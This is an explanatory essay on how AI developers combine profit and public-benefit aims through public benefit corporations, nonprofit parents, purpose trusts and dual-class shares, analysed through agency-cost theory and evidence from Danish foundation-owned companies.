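# Corporate structures for AI developers with commercial and public-benefit aims, and whether holding layers reduce agency costs

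## The legal forms used to combine profit and public benefit

Companies that build advanced AI need very large sums of money, most of it from investors who expect a return. Some have also promised to serve a public purpose, their *mission*, such as developing AI safely or for the benefit of humanity. To meet both commitments, they have borrowed several legal forms from other industries: the public benefit corporation, the nonprofit that controls a business, the purpose trust, and classes of shares with special voting rights.

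Suppose a developer has finished a model that customers are waiting to pay for, but its safety staff want three more months of testing because the model might help someone break into computer networks. Waiting costs revenue and may send customers to a rival. The legal forms differ in who decides whether to wait, whose interests that decision must serve, and who can object if it is wrong.

The *operating company* builds and sells the model. A *holding layer* is an entity, such as a foundation, trust or holding company, that holds the operating company's shares or votes. An ordinary share carries both *voting rights*, the power to decide, which shareholders use mainly to elect directors, and *cash-flow rights*, the claim on profits. Founders can separate the two. A holding layer with most of the votes and little of the profit could insist on the three months of testing and lose almost nothing.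 Whether the people who run it would insist is a question of *agency costs*, the losses that arise when someone acting for another has different interests or better information.

In the United States, where most of the AI developers with such structures are based, the answers run roughly as follows.

| Form | Who chooses the directors | Whom or what they serve | Who can sue over a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
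| Ordinary corporation | Shareholders, normally with one vote per share | The company and its shareholders | Shareholders |
| Public benefit corporation (PBC) | Shareholders | The company and its shareholders, but with a duty to balance profit against other interests | Shareholders above a minimum holding |
| Nonprofit with a for-profit subsidiary | Usually the sitting directors, who also control the subsidiary's board | The nonprofit's charitable purpose | The nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general |
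| Purpose trust | The trust's founder picks the first trustees; the trust document governs later choices | The stated purpose | An enforcer whom the founder or a court appoints |
| Dual-class company | Shareholders, with extra votes for one class | As in an ordinary corporation or PBC | As in an ordinary corporation or PBC |

### The ordinary corporation

Delaware law governs most large American companies. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, the board must run the business for the shareholders' long-term benefit. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Delaware Court of Chancery restated the rule that directors may consider employees, customers or the public "only instrumentally", as a means of benefiting shareholders.

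In practice, the board of a conventional corporation can hold back a model because a disaster would wreck the company's reputation, since doing so serves long-term value. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts do not second-guess business decisions that directors make with care and without a conflict of interest. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports that some scholars therefore consider the public benefit corporation (PBC) form close to redundant, since directors who want to be considerate already can be.

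The difference matters in edge cases, such as when directors openly expect a decision to cost shareholders money permanently, or when control of the company is being sold. In a sale of control, the *Revlon* doctrine, from a 1986 Delaware case, requires an ordinary board to seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. The board could not accept a lower offer just because the buyer seemed more likely to test AI models properly.

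### What the PBC statute requires

Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. The law firm Weil, in *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, counts nearly two dozen that are publicly traded or plan to be soon, in industries including AI. A PBC is still a for-profit company, and the rest of Delaware corporate law applies to it. However, the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires its charter, or founding document, to name at least one specific public benefit. The subchapter defines a public benefit very broadly, as a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. These effects can be artistic, medical, religious or technological.

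Section 365(a) sets out the directors' central duty, which is to manage the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. The section doesn't specify how much weight each should get or which comes first. In the case of the delayed model, one board might give three months of testing great weight and another hardly any, and both could say they had balanced the three interests.

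Directors then get strong protection for how they strike this balance. Under section 365(b), a director satisfies the duties owed to the company and its stockholders if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock does not by itself make a director conflicted, which matters at AI companies, where directors may hold valuable equity. Under section 365(c), unless the charter provides otherwise, an unconflicted director who fails to balance has not acted in bad faith or disloyally for the purposes of the rules on personal liability. Since Delaware companies can waive directors' liability for damages in most cases short of bad faith or disloyalty, a director who forgot to consider the mission would probably owe no damages.

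The company must also report to its stockholders on its mission at least once every two years. The report must include the board's public-benefit objectives, the standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of success. The board sets the objectives, chooses the standards and assesses the results itself, and the company doesn't have to publish the report. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status as Welcoming of Benefit Corporations* (2020) contrasts this with many other states, which require outside evaluations, a designated benefit director or officer, or public annual reports. A Delaware company can choose to require outside certification and publication in its own charter or bylaws.

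Leaving the PBC form is fairly easy, at least legally. A company once needed approval from two-thirds of its outstanding shares to become a PBC or stop being one. Amendments described by Sullivan & Cromwell (2020) cut this to a majority and removed dissenting holders' express right to demand an appraised cash price for their shares. The ordinary procedure for changing a charter now applies. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation* provisions, the board adopts a resolution that the change is advisable, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock approve it. A charter may require a larger vote, and reducing that requirement takes the same larger vote. Further amendments took effect in August 2026, but Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) lists changes to three sections, all outside the PBC subchapter.

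Whoever holds most of the votes in a public benefit corporation (PBC) elects the board that must propose dropping PBC status, and can then approve the proposal. Without a holding layer above it, a PBC's commitment to its mission is therefore about as strong as that majority's. This is a good part of the case for adding a holding layer.

### Who can enforce the balance

Section 367 allows plaintiffs to sue over the balancing duty only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company's shares are listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or stock with a market value of at least $2 million, whichever is less.

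Those rules differ greatly for a large company. In a private developer worth $10 billion with a single class of shares, plaintiffs must hold 2%, or $200 million of stock. If the company lists at the same value, they need only $2 million, or 0.02%. The two thresholds are equal at a value of $100 million, and the gap widens above that. At $500 billion, the private threshold is $10 billion and the listed one is still $2 million. Few shareholders except founders, large funds and corporate backers can meet the private threshold, and these tend to be the shareholders who would profit most from releasing the model on time.

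Members of the public cannot bring the suit. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty under the public-benefit provisions to any person on account of that person's interest in the benefit, or because the company's conduct affects them. Section 367 allows only stockholders who hold enough stock to sue, and the subchapter gives no role to an attorney general or any other official. Someone whom the model injures may have a claim under other law, for instance over a defective product, but cannot ask a court to hold the board to its promise to humanity. To sue on that promise, campaigners would have to buy shares. They could feasibly pool $2 million of stock in a listed company, but they would still face the directors' safe harbor.

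The Delaware Court of Chancery's July 2026 decision in *Drakes Landing* made the strength of that safe harbor clearer. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) note in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that no earlier case law had directly addressed PBCs. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. In January 2025 it was about to break a loan condition that required it to keep $17 million in cash. Two of its lenders, which already owned 25.5% of its common stock, offered $20 million on condition that they could convert roughly $109 million of existing debt into shares. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the company's last funding round, in 2021. Conversion would raise the lenders' stake to nearly 85%. Stockholders with more than half the stock objected in writing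 and asked for a vote, but a committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one.

Holders of nearly 30% of the common stock sued and lost before trial. Cook held that PBC directors have no *Revlon* duty to get the best price, because pursuing price alone conflicts with their duty to balance. The plaintiffs conceded that the committee was disinterested. They argued that it was uninformed because it had not searched hard enough for a better financing offer, which concerns only the stockholders' financial interests. Cook reasoned that a plaintiff must address the three interests that PBC directors have to balance in order to show that they were uninformed. The last part of the safe harbor protects every decision short of waste, which requires that the company receive nothing for what it gave. Cook left open whether courts might examine the sale of a PBC somewhat more closely,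 under what he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny.

The MPower plaintiffs wanted more money, so the case offers little direct guidance on shareholders who think a board has neglected its mission, but the reasoning does not look encouraging for them. The law firm Cooley reads the ruling as requiring plaintiffs to plead that the board failed to inform itself about all three interests. On that reading, a complaint about safety alone might fail just as the complaint about price alone did, although Cook had no such claim before him. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) also points out that MPower's directors won because nobody had properly alleged a failure to balance, so the record did not have to show that they had balanced anything. Shareholders can demand a company's books and records before they sue, and Cook faulted the plaintiffs for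 not having tried.

The public benefit corporation (PBC) form lets directors who care about the mission act on it, but does very little to make other directors do so. A PBC board may delay a model's release by three months without having to argue that the delay will pay for itself, but it would have much the same legal protection if it released the model immediately.

### Dual-class shares

If the law leaves the choice to the board, much depends on who elects the board. The Delaware Code gives each share one vote unless the charter provides for more or fewer, and dual-class companies use that exception. If a company has 100 shares, and the founder holds 10 with ten votes each while the other 90 have one vote each, the founder has 100 of 190 votes, or 53%, but a claim on only 10% of the profits. With ten-vote shares, a founder needs only a little over 9% of the stock for a majority of the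 votes. A charter can also let a special class of stock elect particular directors, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust depends on this arrangement. Delaware gives such a class some protection by requiring a separate class vote on any charter amendment that would adversely change its powers or special rights.

Extra votes do not change the directors' duties or take away other shareholders' right to sue. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, faced such a lawsuit in 2026. Its two founders held ten-vote shares, but their combined vote had fallen from 60% in 2021 to 50.3% as they sold stock and the company issued more, and they were on course to lose their majority by December 2026. According to the National Law Review's *In re Cloudflare*, a board committee approved a plan to turn each ten-vote share into one ordinary share plus one preferred share with nine votes and almost no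 economic value. The company would then hand out a new non-voting share for every ordinary one, and the founders could sell the non-voting shares without losing any votes. Bloomberg Law's *Cloudflare's Restructuring Draws Legal Challenges From Investors* (2026) reported that two retail shareholders sued, claiming the founders could have kept control with stakes as low as 2%.

A judge temporarily blocked the plan after finding a reasonable probability that the committee had not acted in good faith. Its members had used self-deleting messages, and one had privately assured a founder that the committee would come to accept the founders' position. Rutz, in *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* (2026), reported in November that the court had allowed Cloudflare to seek an immediate appeal and had set a January hearing on Meta's plan to create non-voting shares.

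Dual-class shares can protect a cautious founder of an AI developer from investors who want a model released, but they can equally protect an incautious founder because they don't tie votes to a mission. The more the founders' share of the votes exceeds their share of the equity, the less they lose financially from a bad decision.

### The nonprofit parent and the attorney general

A nonprofit can hold the votes instead. It has no shareholders, and the *nondistribution constraint* bars it from paying its surplus to the people who control it. Its directors owe their duties of care and loyalty to its charitable purpose. If it owns a controlling stake in an operating company, it can replace that company's directors and so has final authority over the delayed model. The nonprofit's own directors have no share of the profits, provided they hold no stake in the company.

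Eldar and Ørberg, in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2026), classify nonprofit-controlled businesses by what the nonprofit wants from the business. Some nonprofits want money for their grants and run the company much as any investor would. Others want the company to behave in a certain way, for example by employing people whom other firms will not hire or by developing a technology responsibly. Outside investors are a greater danger to the second group, whose mission requires giving up some profit, than to the first, which shares the investors' interest in profit. An AI developer whose parent exists to keep it safe has this problem.

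*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* states the usual rule that only a nonprofit's own directors and the state attorney general have standing to sue over a breach of duty. The intended beneficiaries, who for an AI nonprofit may be all of humanity, have no standing. The attorney general acts on the public's behalf under state charity law, a role no public official has for a PBC. An attorney general could in principle challenge a charity's board for letting its subsidiary abandon the mission.

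Eldar and Ørberg describe state enforcement as infrequent and often weak, with limited resources. The federal tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), also oversees charities, but it focuses on tax compliance and has little capacity to judge whether a subsidiary's products serve the parent's mission. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, which involved agreements with attorneys general, drew an unusual amount of official attention.

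### The tax limit on foundation ownership

Federal tax law restricts business ownership more tightly for *private foundations*, which typically get their money from one donor or a few, than for *public charities*, such as hospitals, universities and organizations with many small donors. Since 1969, a private foundation has faced a tax on "excess business holdings" if it owns more than 20% of a company's voting stock and does not sell the excess in time. The rate can reach 200%, which in effect makes the tax a prohibition. Congress feared that rich donors would put a company in a foundation, take the tax benefits and keep running the business for their own benefit. The evidence of such abuse was largely anecdotal, and Eldar and Ørberg think the rule targets the wrong people because outside investors endanger a mission more than donors do.

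There are two main exceptions. The first dates from 2017 and is named after the food company Newman's Own. It lets a foundation own a business outright if the foundation holds all the voting rights, the business pays the foundation all its net operating income, and the foundation's major donors and their families do not control both organizations. Eldar and Ørberg conclude that these terms rule out raising money from equity investors and limit what the business can reinvest, so an AI developer could hardly operate under them.

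The other exception covers *program-related investments*, whose main purpose must be charitable, with any income incidental. Low-interest loans to disadvantaged small businesses are a typical example. The foundation has to investigate the recipient beforehand, sign a written agreement on how it will use the money, track the spending and report to the IRS each year. Errors can bring penalties, and many foundations avoid making these investments.

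The excess-holdings tax applies only to private foundations, so public charities can control a company of any size, alongside outside investors. OpenAI's nonprofit could control a fast-growing business because it counted as a public charity. A charity normally owes tax on income from a business unrelated to its purpose, but planners interpret "related" generously. Eldar and Ørberg note that OpenAI could treat revenue from ChatGPT as related to its mission of developing AI for public benefit. Oddly, the law sets few rules for how public charities control companies, even though it leaves private foundations scarcely able to control them at all.

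### Purpose trusts, and Patagonia's split

A trust is another option. In an ordinary trust, the founder hands property to trustees, who manage it for named beneficiaries, and the beneficiaries can sue if the trustees misbehave. The common law generally refused to recognize a noncharitable trust without identifiable beneficiaries because nobody could enforce it. Most states now allow *purpose trusts*, which serve a declared aim rather than named beneficiaries, and Delaware passed a statute in 2008 permitting perpetual ones. The trustees of a perpetual purpose trust can hold a company's voting shares indefinitely and use them for that aim.

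Because the trust has no beneficiaries to enforce its terms, the settlor must appoint an enforcer, and a court will appoint one if the settlor does not. Enforcement depends largely on who is chosen. An enforcer who cares about the mission could sue the trustees for approving the model's release, but one with a financial stake in the company has little reason to challenge a profitable release. Members of the public have no more standing to sue the trustees than they have to sue a PBC.

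The clothing company Patagonia combines several of these devices. Its founder placed voting control in a perpetual purpose trust meant to keep the business environmentally responsible. A separate tax-exempt social-welfare organization holds 98% of the cash-flow rights and spends the money on environmental causes. Control and cash-flow rights are separated for tax reasons. Because the organization that receives the profits does not manage the company, its income counts as passive and is exempt from income tax. The organization is also not a private foundation, so the 20% limit does not apply to it.

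Patagonia's trustees can choose a costlier fabric without reducing their own income, much as a trust that controls an AI developer could choose a later release. The trustees also influence how much money the nonprofit receives. Eldar and Ørberg point out that no rule ensures that the company's income reaches the nonprofit, and that such a structure could also have outside investors.

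## How an extra layer of control can reduce agency costs or move them

The trustees of a holding layer can stop managers who want to release an AI model too early. But the trustees also act on behalf of others, and they may have interests of their own or know too little to judge. Whether the layer is worth having depends on how large the problems with trustees are compared with the problems with managers.

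### What an agency cost consists of

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, described an agency relationship as a contract in which one party, the *principal*, engages another, the *agent*, to perform a service and gives the agent some power to decide. They defined its cost as a sum:

agency cost = monitoring cost + bonding cost + residual loss

Monitoring cost is what the principal spends to observe and control the agent's behavior, including through budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules. Bonding cost is what the agent spends to reassure the principal, for example by guaranteeing compensation for certain kinds of harm. Residual loss is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best.

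For the developer whose safety staff want three more months of testing, the mission's beneficiaries can be treated as the principal. Fees for outside testers are then a monitoring cost. If the managers pay an auditor to certify that they follow their own safety policy, the fee is a bonding cost. If they release the model early anyway and someone uses it to break into a hospital's network, the damage is a residual loss. Some agency costs are worth accepting, because at some point another auditor costs more than the mistakes the auditor would catch.

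The definition fits a public mission imperfectly. Jensen and Meckling were analyzing shareholders, who have a contract with their managers. Humanity has no such contract and cannot set anyone's pay, so someone else must monitor the managers on its behalf, and that monitor is also an agent. Jensen and Meckling noted that agency costs arise "at every level of the organization", because managers cannot perfectly control their subordinates. They were referring to levels below the chief executive, but the same reasoning applies to a level above.

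### Why a second board might help

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, asked how organizations survive when the people who make the decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences. They split a decision into four steps: proposing it (initiation), approving it (ratification), carrying it out (implementation), and measuring the results and setting rewards (monitoring). Initiation and implementation make up *decision management*, while ratification and monitoring make up *decision control*. They hypothesized that such organizations survive by giving different people management and control of the same decision. They found much the same arrangement in large companies, professional partnerships, mutual insurers and charities, all of which have a board that can hire, fire and pay the top managers.

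An AI developer already has a board, so adding a second one needs further justification. Fama and Jensen see the takeover market as the last resort in a company with freely traded shares. If directors and managers collude, an outsider can buy enough shares to replace them. This threat protects investors but does little for a mission, and a bidder who finds the board too cautious could use it against the mission. If investors elect the directors, nobody in the approval process has the job of refusing a profitable release, but a holding layer can give someone that job.

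Who sits on the board of the extra layer matters a great deal. Nobody can take over a nonprofit by buying its shares, so Fama and Jensen thought that a nonprofit board of insiders and experts chosen by those insiders would provide "little assurance against collusion and expropriation of donations". They observed that nonprofit boards generally have few if any voting insiders and often choose their own successors. Most members are substantial donors who serve without pay, which shows other donors that they take the job seriously. If an AI developer's chief executive also sits on the foundation board above it, the same person helps to propose a release and then to approve it.

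The only donor-funded nonprofit they knew of without a controlling board of donors was the Roman Catholic Church, which relies more on bonding. A priest's vows keep him from having a family whose needs would compete with the Church's, and his training is worth little to other employers. AI executives are in nearly the opposite position because rival developers would gladly hire them.

A board of outsiders may not understand what it is approving. University trustees, for example, are seldom experts in research. Fama and Jensen describe how these trustees rely on faculty senates, appointments committees and outside peer review, and on fixed terms for deans and presidents that end with a formal evaluation. Trustees who oversee an AI developer need similar arrangements, because they will probably approve whatever the company's executives propose if those executives are their only source on what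 a model can do.

### Two objectives, only one of them measured

A company's accounts show profit every quarter, but they mostly leave out the benefit of a safer model, especially if that benefit is an attack that never happened. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analyzed how incentives work when some results are easier to measure than others. Their main example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. A bonus makes people work harder, but it also shifts their effort toward the tasks it rewards.

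Suppose an executive divides effort between commercial work, which the accounts measure exactly, and safety work, which nobody can measure. In this simple case, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus on commercial work reduces to

bonus per unit = *v* − *k* × *s*

Here *v* is the value to the principal of one more unit of commercial effort, *s* is the value of one more unit of safety effort, and *k* is the amount of safety effort the executive drops for each extra unit of commercial effort. If *v* and *s* are both $1 and *k* is one half, the best bonus is 50 cents. If *s* is $2 instead, the best bonus is zero, even though commercial effort is still valuable and perfectly measured.

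They also proved that a flat wage beats any bonus in jobs where effort moves freely between tasks and the unmeasured task is essential. The result assumes that people are willing to do some work without extra pay. Someone on a flat wage then gains nothing by favoring one task, so they are willing to divide their time as the principal asks.

Putting everyone at an AI developer on flat pay is hardly realistic when its rivals offer shares. In their work on job design, Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with weak ones. On that logic, executives could hold stock while a separate body on flat pay looked after the mission. Restrictions can also replace incentives when performance is hard to measure. For example, a developer can ban the release of a model before testing ends without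 having to put a value on safety.

This works only to the extent that the tasks can be separated. Two teachers can teach basic skills and essay writing at different times of day, but choosing a model's release date is both a commercial and a safety decision. The executives will still prepare the release proposal, and their stock will give them a reason to make the release look safe.

Investors and the mission's beneficiaries are also rival principals of the same managers. Three more months of testing may reduce the beneficiaries' residual loss and increase the investors', so the size of an agency cost depends on whose loss it is. Investors have more power over the managers because they can vote, sue and withhold the next round of funding, while the public can do none of these.

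### Who monitors the monitor

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, studied organizations with three levels: a principal, a supervisor, and an agent who does the work. In his example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the employer sees only that the parts arrive. A production engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults, but can understate it.

If the employer can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, it can pay the engineer a fixed salary, so that lying brings no gain, and lower the worker's pay for each reported fault. This arrangement fails if the worker can pay the engineer secretly. Suppose each reported fault costs the worker $100 and the engineer has found five. The worker would pay up to $500 for a clean report, and the engineer, whose salary stays the same, gains from any bribe, so the employer can expect a clean report every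 time. Tirole concludes that in this extreme case the supervisor is "completely useless" and the employer would not hire one.

Tirole expected most hidden payments to take some form other than money. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, whose studies of a French accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly found that foremen mostly sided with their workers and were a poor source of information about their own shops. Trustees above an AI developer might value reappointment, early access to models, or staying on good terms with executives they see every month. Because their pay is flat, they have no reason to chase profit, but they also have little to lose by returning an executive's favor.

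Tirole's model allows two solutions. The principal can tie the supervisor's pay to a later outcome that reflects true quality, or a risk-neutral supervisor can take on all the gains and losses. Both require an outcome that people can measure and base payments on, but nobody can own the value of preventing a disaster.

The remaining remedies are weaker. Long relationships make secret bargains easier to keep, and Tirole thought this could explain why organizations use outside consultants and civil servants who move between posts. He also expected organizations to fall back on impersonal rules, which give a supervisor less discretion to use in such bargains. For an AI developer, these ideas suggest term limits for trustees, independent testers and release criteria fixed in advance. But a trustee may have to leave just after learning how the company works, and a fixed rule will sometimes block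 a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

### The reduce-or-relocate test

These arguments lead to a simple test. Let *A*₀ be the agency cost at the operating company without a holding layer, and *A*₁ the agency cost there once the layer exists, both measured as losses to the mission's beneficiaries. The layer has its own monitoring cost *m*, which is what others spend on watching it. It also has a bonding cost *b*, which its members spend on showing good faith, and a residual loss *r* from their own failures. The layer helps only if

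*A*₀ − *A*₁ > *m* + *b* + *r*

A loss counts against the company if managers deceived or bypassed the trustees, and against the holding layer if the trustees could have stopped the decision that caused it but let it through, so that no loss is counted twice. The trustees' salaries count as part of the cost of monitoring the company.

The following figures are invented and are in millions of dollars a year. They compare the same developer with no holding layer, under a faithful trust, and under a captured trust, whose trustees have come to side with the managers.

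| | No trust | Faithful trust | Captured trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company: monitoring | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Company: bonding | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Company: residual loss | 85 | 25 | 25 |
| Trust: monitoring | – | 5 | 5 |
| Trust: bonding | – | 3 | 3 |
| Trust: residual loss | – | 12 | 60 |
| **Total** | **100** | **70** | **118** |

The faithful trust removes $50 million of agency cost at the company and adds $20 million of its own, for a net reduction of $30 million. Under the captured trust, the managers still submit each release for approval and hide no more than they would from faithful trustees, but the trustees approve releases that they should have stopped. The public still suffers $85 million of harm, of which $60 million is now the trustees' responsibility. This is a *relocated agency cost*, and the extra supervision costs another $18 million.

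The company's figures are the same in the last two columns, so someone who studied only the managers could not tell the two trusts apart. Trustees also don't have to be perfect for a trust to reduce agency costs. With these numbers, the trust breaks even when its own residual loss is $42 million.

Nobody can fill in such a table for a real AI developer, because nobody knows the cost of the harm that a delay prevents. The available evidence is indirect: who appoints the trustees, who briefs them, what they would lose by blocking a release, and whether they have ever blocked one. If they never have, it may be because they deterred bad proposals or because they approve everything.

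### Controlling a business for its money or for its conduct

The agency costs to look for depend on why a nonprofit controls a business. Eldar and Ørberg call the business *income-generating* if the nonprofit controls it for the money, and *socially oriented* if the nonprofit controls it so that it behaves in a certain way.

The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, shows how loosely a nonprofit is tied to a business it owns for income. It owned a successful drug company, but the company needed to reinvest while the trust needed steady money for its charitable work. The trustees sold their shares, the last of them in 1995, and moved to a diversified portfolio, from which the trust could go on funding research.

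The Greyston Foundation, an American community-development charity, could not sell its bakery so easily, because Greyston Bakery hires people without interviews or background checks, and those jobs are a large part of what the foundation exists to provide. A controller of this kind may not need a share of the profits. At Cafédirect, a British seller of fair-trade coffee, for example, a nonprofit holds a single "golden share" with a veto over changes that would compromise the company's principles.

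Each model has its own typical failure. In an income-generating structure, Eldar and Ørberg worry most about *nonprofit mission drift*, in which the money never reaches the charity's beneficiaries. The company may keep its earnings, or the foundation may hoard what it receives. A Danish government survey found that 64.4% of the country's industrial foundations paid out nothing in 1982. In a later case, a Danish foundation wholly owned a company that had distributed only 6% of its surplus, and half of that amount went to the foundation's stated purposes. The foundation argued that the company was investing and making its own donations, but regulators rejected this argument.

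Regulators can detect this kind of drift because they can measure the money involved. Denmark passed a foundation law in 1984, and American private foundations must distribute at least 5% of their assets each year. Eldar and Ørberg consider hoarding by the foundations themselves largely solved in the main legal systems that allow nonprofit control.

The socially oriented model is prone to *for-profit mission drift*, in which the company keeps its social label but pursues profit. A lender to the poor may lend to its better-off applicants, or a "green" manufacturer may sell goods that harm the environment. Such a company also takes subsidies meant for the mission, from donors whose gifts the nonprofit invested in it and from customers who paid extra for the cause. Certification can help where the mission is to serve a definite group, as with American lenders certified for serving low-income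 customers. Eldar and Ørberg think certification is much less practical for public goods such as responsible AI development, where it is hard to specify what an inspector should measure.

### What evidence about profit can tell an AI developer

Research on Danish industrial foundations mainly concerns the income-generating model. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) found that foundation-owned companies performed better economically when the foundation was more separate from the company.

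Earlier studies found that companies owned by such foundations were about as profitable as others. Simple agency theory would predict poor results, because the foundations' boards usually appoint their own members, receive fixed pay and face no threat of takeover, and private parties generally cannot sue them for mismanagement. The findings are evidence that people can supervise a business well without a financial stake in it, and they count against the most pessimistic reading of Tirole's model.

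Hansmann and Thomsen studied profitability, so their findings are weaker evidence that foundation directors can protect a mission than that they can oversee a business. They suggest that distance from the company makes directors "virtual owners", who see its results much as profit-seeking outside owners would. Trustees responsible for AI safety have to notice risks that do not show up in those results. Distance could help them by making friendships with executives less likely, or hurt them by cutting them off from the engineers who understand the models. Profitability data cannot show which effect is larger.

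In an income-generating company, high profits suit both the foundation and the outside investors, though they may disagree about whether to take dividends now or reinvest. In a socially oriented company, high profits can be a bad sign, since a developer that cuts its testing short may look more successful for years.

The businesses also differ. Eldar and Ørberg find that income-generating nonprofits typically own consumer brands or makers of patented medicines, whose steady sales bring in cash even in a downturn, but advanced AI developers need large amounts of outside capital. A major investor can threaten to withhold money or hire away the staff, which Eldar and Ørberg warn may give it power over a nonprofit board even if the board is formally independent and holds all the votes.

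## Danish industrial foundations: what 110 companies show about a second board

Most of the statistical evidence on holding layers comes from Denmark. Industrial foundations are nonprofits that own controlling stakes in businesses. They control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest corporations, including the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping company A. P. Møller-Maersk and the drug company Novo Nordisk. Typically, a founder near the end of a career gave the shares to a foundation instead of selling them or leaving them to heirs. Such a gift is irrevocable under Danish law.

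Simple agency theory predicts poor results when self-appointing directors on fixed pay control a company. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, found that Danish foundation directors' pay was also low, averaging about $13,600 a year, a third of what directors of listed Danish companies earned. A tenth received nothing. The state regulator can replace directors for gross violations of the law or the charter, but not for running a company poorly.

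Yet the companies' returns are similar to those of other companies. Between 1982 and 1992, large foundation-owned companies earned an average of 11.4% on their equity, compared with 11.3% for family-owned companies and 10.9% for companies with dispersed shareholders. Between 2003 and 2008, foundation-owned companies earned 11.1%, compared with 12.7% for all listed Danish companies. None of these differences is statistically significant, and the foundation-owned companies' earnings fluctuated less.

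Hansmann and Thomsen rejected several easy explanations. The old tax break applied to the founder's gift, and foundation-owned companies pay the same taxes as others afterwards. They sell more abroad than other Danish companies, so they probably face more competition. They borrow less, so lenders are unlikely to monitor them closely. Their foundation directors are 64 years old on average, so the prospect of a better job is unlikely to motivate them. Founders may well have handed over only their best companies, but half the companies in the study had been under foundation ownership for more than five decades, long enough for any initial advantage to fade.

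The comparison with other companies is still unreliable. Foreign buyers often take over the most profitable investor-owned companies, which then leave the Danish stock exchange and drop out of the figures, while foundations generally refuse to sell. A foundation that is short of capital may also invest only in its best projects, which raises the average return even though the company passes up other worthwhile ones.

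### Measuring the distance between foundation and company

Because of these problems, Hansmann and Thomsen compared foundations with one another. They started from an official list of about 1,100 and kept those whose companies in 2006 had at least 50 employees, about $4.5 million in assets or about $6 million in sales. They also required the foundation to hold more than half the votes and excluded banks and other financial companies. This left 110 companies, with about five years of accounts for each between 2003 and 2008.

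Some of these foundations are barely separate from their companies. The same people sit on both boards and declare which organization they are acting for at a given moment, and the foundation has no staff or office. Other foundations share no directors with the company, have their own staff and premises, and may control several businesses. In a 2013 working paper covering 113 companies, Hansmann and Thomsen called this separation *managerial distance*. The 2018 version measures it with a Foundation Governance Index, which gives one point for each of six features.

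| Feature | A company scores 1 if | Share scoring 1 | Return on assets if 1 | Return on assets if 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board separation | No more than two foundation directors sit on the company's board | 41% | 6.4% | 3.8% |
| Private outside owners | Others own some of the shares, which do not trade publicly | 29% | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| Listed shares | Some of the shares trade on the stock exchange | 13% | 10.6% | 4.2% |
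| Multiple companies | The foundation owns more than one company | 27% | 7.4% | 4.1% |
| Separate premises | Foundation and company have different addresses | 24% | 7.3% | 4.2% |
| General charitable purpose | The foundation's charter commits it to charity in general | 73% | 5.4% | 4.0% |

Return on assets is profit before interest and tax as a percentage of everything the company owns. The proportions are of yearly observations, since a company's score can change. The average score was 2.1, and the highest possible score is five because outside shares are either private or listed.

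Each feature has its own rationale. Directors who sit on both boards have to monitor themselves. A stock price gives the foundation an outside measure of the company's performance that is hard to ignore. Owning a second company lets the foundation compare the two, and makes a threat to sell one of them more believable. Charitable giving gives the directors a reason to want profits that they would otherwise lack.

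Two of the six features concern whether the company has outside investors, rather than whether it has an independent second board. Outside investors have their own money at stake and will complain if the company performs badly. That pressure may be healthy for a brewery, but a high score on these two features could be a bad sign for an AI developer whose holding layer is meant to resist investors.

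### Higher scores and higher profits

Companies that scored zero or one earned about 3% on their assets, and those that scored five earned 12.6%. Hansmann and Thomsen warn against reading such averages as cause and effect, for example by concluding that a foundation could nearly double its company's return by removing one director from a board. The six features tend to occur together, and larger companies score higher and earn more.

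The main regression therefore controls for the year and for the company's size, age and industry. Each additional point on the index is then associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.9. The average company in the sample had a return of 5.0%, so a typical difference in scores, 1.2 points, corresponds to a return about a quarter higher.

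If the relationship is causal, a second board is very cheap relative to its benefit. For a company with $100 million in assets, one index point is worth $1.1 million a year. Fees for six foundation directors, the average number, total about $82,000.

The version in the *Journal of Legal Analysis*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2021), keeps the title and the 110 companies, and again describes the relationship as strong and robust. The data cannot show which feature matters most. In the 2018 version, with all six features entered as separate variables, only private outside ownership came close to significance, at the loose 10% level. Board separation reached the same level when tested alongside an index of the other five.

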